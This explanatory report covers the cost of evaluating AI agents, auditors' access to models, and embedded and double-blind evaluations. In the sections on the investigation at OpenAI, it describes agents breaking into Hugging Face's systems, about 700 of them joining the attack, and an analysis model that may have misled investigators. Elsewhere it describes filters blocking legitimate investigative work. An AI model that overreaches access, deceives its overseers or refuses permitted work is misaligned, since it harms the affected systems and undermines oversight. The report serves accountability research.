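The $40,000 paid for only one attempt at each task, but agents often succeed at a task once and fail the next time. In one example that Hugging Face cites, an agent's success rate fell from 60 percent on a single attempt to 25 percent when it had to succeed on all eight attempts at the same task. If each attempt had an independent 60 percent chance of success on every task, the agent would have passed all eight less than 2 percent of the time (0.6⁸ ≈ 0.017). It must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and erratic on others, a difference that a single attempt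 at each task can't reveal.

Repeating every test eight times would raise the leaderboard's cost eightfold, to about $320,000. It would make random error only about 2.8 times smaller, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts.

METR spent more than $10,000 on six long runs in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both appeared to make progress, but their improvements disappeared when METR retested the final programs. Computing for the agents' experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, so cheaper tokens would have saved little. METR notes that its setup was probably inefficient.

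### Why testers can't shrink agent tests much

Testers learned to run older benchmarks with far less computing. These benchmarks consisted of fixed questions with short answers, and many of the questions were useless for comparing models because almost every model got them right or almost every model got them wrong. Researchers found they could cut the computing for HELM, a large set of such tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. Others replaced a 14,000-question test with 100 well-chosen questions, with an error of only about 2 percent.

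The best method for reducing the cost of agent benchmarks keeps only tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier attempts completed, which cuts costs by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Each remaining task still requires a long, expensive run, and because results vary between attempts, testers have to repeat the tasks they keep more often, which uses up much of the saving. Hugging Face found no general way to reduce the cost of benchmarks in which the agent has to train a model.

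With reductions by these factors, running the leaderboard eight times would cost about $91,000 to $160,000, compared with $3,200 or less if the savings possible on older tests applied.

These methods are also designed to preserve rankings, but a watchdog sometimes needs an actual error rate, such as how often a benefits chatbot gives claimants the wrong deadline. If the watchdog removed every question that chatbots usually answer correctly, the measured error rate would be too high.

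### Small budgets make models look less capable

A tester can also save money by stopping the agent early, but this changes the result. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the same models under different token budgets. It reported the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has an 80 percent chance of completing.

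On the institute's cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the leading models' time horizon from roughly two hours to 14 hours. Models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only when given at least 10 million tokens. On a harder exercise that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the hardest ones first. AISI estimates that a task requires thousands of tokens if it takes a person a minute, millions if it takes an hour, and billions if it takes a week. Newer models also gain more from a larger budget than older ones do. AISI's estimate of recent progress was about 60 percent steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A watchdog with a small budget could therefore underestimate both what the latest model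 can do and how fast models are improving.

The extra tokens quickly become expensive. At Neon's price of $3 per million input tokens, 2.5 million tokens cost $7.50 and 50 million cost $150. For 78 tasks, the number of cybersecurity tasks AISI analysed, the total would rise from $585 to $11,700. Eight attempts at each task, using 50 million tokens per attempt, would cost $93,600. The real cost could be higher, because output tokens cost more, or lower, because developers discount repeated text and some agents finish early.

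Small test budgets mainly lead watchdogs to underestimate what a model can do. If a model completes a dangerous task on a small budget, the watchdog has shown that it has that ability. If the model fails, the watchdog can say only that it failed within that budget. A small group should therefore be more cautious about declaring a model safe than about reporting a dangerous ability.

Larger test budgets don't always help. AISI found the largest gains where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, so a campaign group testing a chatbot's answers to patients may lose little by keeping its tests short.

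### What a watchdog can afford

METR spent $8.2 million in 2024. The table compares that with the cost of several tests and with a hypothetical group's annual budget of $500,000.

| Test | Cost | Share of METR's 2024 spending | Share of a $500,000 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench, one agent once | $9,500 | 0.1% | 2% |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, one attempt per task | $40,000 | 0.5% | 8% |
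| PaperBench, six agents three times each | $171,000 | 2% | 34% |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, eight attempts per task | $320,000 | 4% | 64% |

METR could pay for any of these tests once, but keeping up with new releases would be harder. The eightfold version of the leaderboard costs about $36,000 per model, so testing 30 Google models in a year would cost almost $1.1 million. That is 13 percent of what METR spent in 2024, and it would cover only one developer. The smaller group could not afford half that amount.

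The same sums are negligible for a developer. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing power rented at short notice, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That would pay for a $320,000 test every eight and a half minutes throughout the quarter. The company has also signed leases and purchase commitments worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

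The EvalEval Coalition concludes that the cost of evaluating AI has become an "accountability barrier". It argues that academics, government institutes and journalists now run out of money before they reach the limits of their technical ability. If developers are the only ones who can afford reliable results, they end up evaluating themselves. OpenAI has made a cheaper version of its PaperBench benchmark because many groups could not afford the original.

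The conclusion is convincing for a small group that wants to test many agents thoroughly, but weaker as a general claim about watchdogs. The article gives no example of a newsroom or campaign group that abandoned an investigation because of these costs, and most watchdogs don't need to rank nine models on nine benchmarks. BAFA's bias test of a commercial model needed only 340 short queries. At METR, where the founder sees hiring as the main constraint, a larger computing budget would not provide more people to design tests and interpret results.

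### Ways to lower the cost

Groups could save money by sharing results. Hugging Face says that a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run nearly the same test and publish only a final score that nobody else can build on. The coalition's Every Eval Ever project offers a common format for detailed results and software that converts existing logs. A second group could then study the failures in a $9,500 PaperBench run without paying to repeat it. It could also use a tool such as Transluce's Docent to ask new questions about the same transcripts.

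Sharing test results works best when several groups have the same question. Someone still has to pay for the first run on each new model, and a watchdog that relies on a developer's logs has to trust that they are complete. Developers also have little reason to publish runs that make their products look bad.

A better choice of software can save even more. On a benchmark of web tasks, one combination of model and harness cost $1,577 and succeeded 40 percent of the time, while another cost $171 and succeeded 42 percent. A watchdog can try several harnesses on a few tasks before it pays for the full test. It has less choice when it tests a particular commercial agent, because the harness is part of the product.

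Testers can also run a cheap first test on many tasks and spend the rest of the money on the suspicious ones. Researchers have used a similar method to rank models, testing all of them roughly and then the leaders in detail. A watchdog would have to confirm its findings with fresh attempts, because an alarming result from one run may be due to chance. AISI is working on ways to predict a model's results at a large budget from cheaper runs. This would help small groups more than most, but AISI still treats the accuracy of such predictions as an open question.

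Token prices are falling. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the models behind the coalition's figures, cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. Neon costs a fifth as much. According to Anthropic's IPO filing, customers' cost per task is 40 percent lower with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, as reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026).

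Cheaper tokens don't necessarily make tests cheaper. Neon's token prices are 25 percent below Carbon's, but in Artificial Analysis' tests it cost only 17 percent less per task, at $6.44, because it used more tokens. If token prices fell by 40 percent but a fair test needed 20 times as many tokens, as in AISI's comparison, the test would cost 12 times as much.

A watchdog also can't always choose the cheapest model. For its own data work, it might pick Neon, which averaged $6.86 per task in a test of coding agents, instead of Claude Fable 5.2, which averaged $15.47. But if it wants to investigate Fable, it has to pay to run Fable.

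Subsidies could cover what remains. Governments already pay for some testing through bodies such as AISI, which is sharing its methods with partners in other countries. Philanthropic grants can also help. Epoch AI's $22.7 million grant would pay for about 70 of the $320,000 tests, though it also has to pay for staff. Developers can donate tokens too, but this makes evaluators depend on the companies they examine.

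A funder could get more from the same money by paying for one set of repeated tests on each major model and publishing the full logs. With $1 million a year, it could test about 28 models at the leaderboard's cost of $36,000 each. Small groups could spend their own money on questions these tests don't cover, such as how a model treats claimants in their country. They would need a say in choosing the tests, because a set designed mainly to compare coding ability would be of little use to a welfare rights group.

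## Access to models and dependence on the companies being watched

A watchdog with enough money can test a public model as often as it likes, but it needs the developer's permission to inspect the model's internal workings, read the developer's records or try an unreleased version. More queries and computing power can make up for missing access in some audits but make almost no difference in others.

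### Measuring what access is worth

Goyal and colleagues measured this trade-off in simulated audits. A small neural network, called a probe, played the auditor. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the audited model's answers (black-box access). At higher levels it also received the numbers that the model calculates in its hidden layers, the stages between input and output. Researchers call this white-box access. The procedure had five steps:

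1. The researchers chose something an auditor might want to know, such as whether a reply is a lie, and a score for how well the probe does.
2. They set the amounts of three resources: how many layers the probe could see, how many queries it could make, and how large the probe was.
3. They trained the probe on cases with known answers and scored it on new ones.
4. They repeated this 64 times for each combination of resources and kept the best score.
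5. They drew curves connecting the combinations that gave the same score.

If an auditor with 1,000 queries and no view of the hidden layers does exactly as well as one with 100 queries and a view of one layer, both are on the same curve. The first auditor's 900 extra queries make up for not seeing the layer. If extra queries never improve the score, no number of them can make up for it.

None of the three resources is human labour, but a coding agent can help an auditor write queries and train a probe. The study is therefore relevant to agents mainly where more queries or a larger probe improve the audit.

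### Three audits with different needs

The first audit estimated a fairness gap, which is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

gap = |E[*f*(*x*) | group 1] − E[*f*(*x*) | group 2]|

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's prediction for a person with characteristics *x*. If a bank's model approves 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the gap is 0.10.

In the second audit, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input. For example, a bank might show an auditor one applicant's approval as if it were the model's answer for another. The third audit looked for lies in the replies of four open-weight language models instructed either to tell the truth or to deceive.

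The table shows how much each resource helped. The score for the last two audits is the probability that the probe rates a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Audit | More access | More queries | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | Error falls by 0.04–0.10 with larger probes | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 |
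| Manipulated answers | Score rises by about 0.19 in total | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Lies | Score rises by 0.13 with the first visible layer, then by 0.01 or less per layer | Score rises by 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Score rises by at most 0.035 |

Access adds little to the fairness audit because the model's answers already contain the information the auditor needs. The main difficulty is collecting enough answers, which a watchdog can do with money and an agent. If an auditor counted the bank's approvals for 50 men and 50 women, the typical error would be about 0.095, almost as large as the gap itself. With 5,000 of each, the error would fall to about 0.01.

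Detecting manipulated answers depends on access to the model. A probe given only yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however many queries it made. The researchers had chosen substitute answers that the model was about as confident in as the real ones, so the answers themselves didn't reveal the swap.

For detecting lies, much more training data almost made up for having no access to the model's hidden layers. Probes trained on 3,000 conversations without any hidden layers scored 0.90 on average, compared with 0.92 for probes trained on 100 conversations with one layer. Probes trained on 3,000 conversations with one layer scored 0.98. An auditor negotiating with a developer could therefore get most of the benefit by asking for only the layer nearest the output.

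### How far these results apply

The first two audits used about 3,000 small classifiers that the researchers trained themselves, each of which was given only five pieces of information about a case. The lie audit used real language models of up to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), but its conversations came from a benchmark. Keeping the best of 64 runs also overstates how well the probes perform, because a real auditor wouldn't know in advance which run was best. However, a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources.

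The lie detectors also worked badly on unfamiliar lies. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on to 0.67 on other kinds. Training on more conversations often made this worse, probably because the detectors learned details specific to the first kind. A watchdog with full access could still miss a form of deception it hadn't thought to look for.

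Watchdogs also have defences against manipulation that the simulations left out. The researchers who caught TikTok giving false explanations knew what their own test accounts had done, so they didn't need to see inside its algorithm. Using ordinary customer accounts makes it harder for a company to give auditors special answers.

### Six days inside OpenAI

Investigating an incident may require internal records and interviews with staff, which the simulations didn't cover. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation.

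The researchers investigated seven agreed questions, and OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between June 26 and July 13. The inquiry did not cover the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's internal investigation, or its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased others. They believed OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it.

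Agents made the inquiry possible in the time available. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and used agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. They also made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart, which the researchers didn't notice for some time.

The agents could read only what OpenAI supplied. On the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. More labour could not have recovered the transcripts missing from this set. After the researchers pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had.

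On the same day, OpenAI published its own 37-page account, according to Fortune (2026). The outside researchers had not seen it beforehand, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

According to The Decoder, METR believes a thorough investigation would require investigators to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they could also have parts of the training data removed to see whether the behaviour changes. Most of this access can come only from the developer.

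### Less time to test new models

Evaluators who test models before release usually have much less access than this. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers said they now had only days to study a model, instead of weeks. Researchers often share one connection to the model, with a limit on how many tokens they can use in a given time.

The rate limit can matter more than the price. OpenAI first limited the outside researchers to 40 million tokens a minute and later raised the limit to 400 million. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged 5 million tokens each, reading them all once would take about two hours and 40 minutes at the first rate and 16 minutes at the second. A group sharing a slower connection might not finish before the release, however much money it had.

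These tests are voluntary. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators therefore have to stay on a company's "good side". He attributes the short deadlines and limited connections to this.

### Evaluators who work inside the companies

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to that of the companies' own staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for them on the grounds that a model can cause harm inside a company long before its release, as in the Hugging Face incident, and that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. An evaluator who sees only the finished model cannot assess either kind of risk. Apollo Research does this work, so it has an interest in the outcome.

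Both companies had publicly promised these evaluators editorial independence, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that they privately sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Proposals included having company staff watch the evaluators work and barring anyone from working inside two developers at once. The second rule would be harder for a small group to follow, because it couldn't send the same specialist to both companies at the same time.

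Anthropic announced the broader arrangement first. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that six METR evaluators have access comparable to an employee's and that Anthropic can't veto their reports. If all six are technical staff, they make up nearly a quarter of METR's technical team.

Anthropic can still redact reports. The first was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster.

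METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to list the important evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers, including other researchers, therefore know that the evidence exists but can't check METR's reading of it. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The assessment also took little labour compared with the size of the company, which has thousands of employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team did the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs for eleven weeks, including about fifteen interviews. That is roughly half a year of work for one person.

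### OpenAI's narrower terms

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with access limited to agreed areas. The team may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

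Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. From early December 2026, its staff have six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI must approve each staff member and decides whether to grant any further access. Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused.

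OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce gets to examine internal-only models, but the agreement bars it from publishing any results about them. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on it privately.

Transluce itself writes that this access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of groups but agrees that the terms fall short of the pledge. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

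### Keeping the test secret from the developer

Embedded evaluators address only the developer's secrecy. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that saw the questions could train a model to answer them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a way to protect both sides' secrets, which Google announced in August 2026.

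The test runs inside an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents neither Google nor the evaluator can read. Google submits the model, the evaluator submits the questions, and both approve what will run. Software from the nonprofit OpenMined manages the process. The evaluator never sees the model's weights (the learned numbers that define it), and Google never sees the questions or the answers.

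According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, two evaluators tried double-blind evaluation on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on standards for auditing AI, used unpublished questions from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own.

The method gives an auditor black-box access with better secrecy. That is enough for a bias test, which needs only the model's answers, but it doesn't let anyone inspect hidden layers or training records. The developer also has to agree to each test, so a newsroom couldn't use the method without the company's knowledge. Flash-Lite is a small, inexpensive model, and the enclaves ran on Google's own cloud service. The pilot shows that the method works on a commercial product, but it doesn't yet show that a developer will offer it for its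 most powerful models.

### Who gets in

The groups inside Anthropic and OpenAI are mostly specialists in AI safety. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It mentions early talks with Hugging Face as well. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has named a newsroom, a civil-rights group or an organization that represents people affected by automated decisions.

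One reason for this is that embedded evaluators need to understand how tests of advanced models go wrong. Another is that a developer would be taking a large risk by giving reporters its trade secrets. But specialists in loss of control may not check whether a chatbot gives benefit claimants the wrong deadline, so the choice of evaluator affects which harms anyone looks for. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety research.

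The companies choose their own reviewers, which concerns experts, according to Reuters. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture's share would average at least $200 million a year, or at least about 24 times what METR spent in 2024. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. If large consulting firms become the standard choice, small watchdogs could lose their access to AI companies just as such access becomes normal.

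Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. An independent body that chose the evaluators and paid them from a common fund would remove one source of pressure on them. It could also reserve places for groups that study ordinary users.

### Testing without the company's permission

Watchdogs that get no special access from developers can still test public products, but the company's terms of service may forbid it. Platforms commonly ban fake accounts and automated browsing, so the researchers who audited X had to avoid being suspended.

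In the United States, breaking such terms is less likely to be a crime than it once seemed. The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States* narrowed the main federal anti-hacking law, so people entitled to use a system don't violate that law merely by using the system for a forbidden purpose. In 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't clearly extend to tests for bias. Companies can still close accounts or sue for breach of contract, and the cost of a lawsuit may deter a small group.

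Goyal and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Longpre and colleagues for a "safe harbor", in which developers would promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their models in good faith and follow agreed rules. This would place little burden on developers and would help the groups with the fewest lawyers.

The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further and gives researchers a right to certain data. Under Article 40, vetted researchers can request non-public data from the largest platforms and search engines to study serious risks to society. Researchers at nonprofits can also qualify for access to data that is public on the platform. The article doesn't expressly permit fake test accounts, and a newsroom working alone may not qualify.

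No comparable right covers AI developers' internal records in the United States. California's SB 53 requires developers to report some serious incidents, but Goyal and colleagues note that the law's definition of these incidents didn't cover the Hugging Face breach. The definition is limited to cases such as death, injury and catastrophic risk, and excludes behaviour during an evaluation. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require audits of the leading developers. Until a law like this passes, outsiders will mostly have to rely on what companies offer.

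### Free tokens and the need for goodwill

Watchdogs also depend on developers for tools. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but it accepts free tokens. During the Hugging Face inquiry it used about $400,000 worth, equal to 5 percent of its 2024 spending. Bot Mutiny reports that METR also used free tokens at Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. OpenAI is paying for the computing in Transluce's pilot.

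Tokens can't pay salaries, so they create less of a conflict than cash. But they determine how much an evaluator can investigate, and a company can withdraw them. METR says its researchers knew during the inquiry that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, including the unflattering finding that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had taken part in the attack. Readers will find it much harder to judge how the worry about future access affected what the report left out or softened.

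The company's tools can also affect the analysis. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it was one of the models involved in the attack. They found that it often accepted the attacking agents' view of events uncritically, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose. Researchers could check its analysis with a model from another developer, but only if the company under investigation let them share its records outside the company.

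A commercial model may also refuse legitimate work. OpenAI's filters against hacking hindered the investigation until the company removed them for the researchers. OpenMined reports that Hugging Face had to stop using commercial AI services to read the logs of its own breach. A small newsroom investigating a cyberattack would have little chance of getting an exemption before its deadline.

### Confidential sources and open-weight models

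When a reporter gives a leaked document to a commercial agent, the agent sends the text to the AI company's servers. If the document came from someone who works at that company, the reporter has sent it to the source's employer. Even a document with no name on it may identify the source if only a few people had a copy.

Companies can promise not to read or keep customers' data, and some sell services that store nothing after each request. A reporter can't easily verify such a promise, and a court can override it. In May 2025, a federal court hearing *The New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The obligation ended that September. According to OpenAI, the order didn't affect business customers with a zero-retention agreement, so a customer's protection can depend on the type of contract.

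An open-weight model avoids most of these problems. A newsroom can run it on a computer with no internet connection, so the developer can't see the work, change the model or cut off access. The newsroom can also keep the exact version it used and repeat the analysis years later if someone challenges it. A campaign group can freely study the model's hidden layers, as Goyal and colleagues did.

The main drawbacks of open-weight models are their weaker ability and the equipment they need. A model with 24 billion parameters needs about 12 gigabytes of memory if it stores each parameter in half a byte, so a good desktop computer can run it. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 35 gigabytes, and the largest open-weight models need a server. A small model may be good enough to sort or search records, but it will fail more often on long coding tasks. A watchdog also can't learn much about a closed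 model by studying an open-weight one. In the lie-detection audit, probes with only the text of the replies scored from 0.78 to 0.91, depending on the model they examined.

A reporter can have a commercial agent write and test a script on invented records with the same columns as the real ones, then run the finished script offline on the confidential files. If a step requires a model to read those files, the reporter can use an open-weight one. The reporter has to keep the real files out of any folder the commercial agent can open. Error messages may contain lines from the real records, so the reporter also has to check them before pasting them back to the agent.
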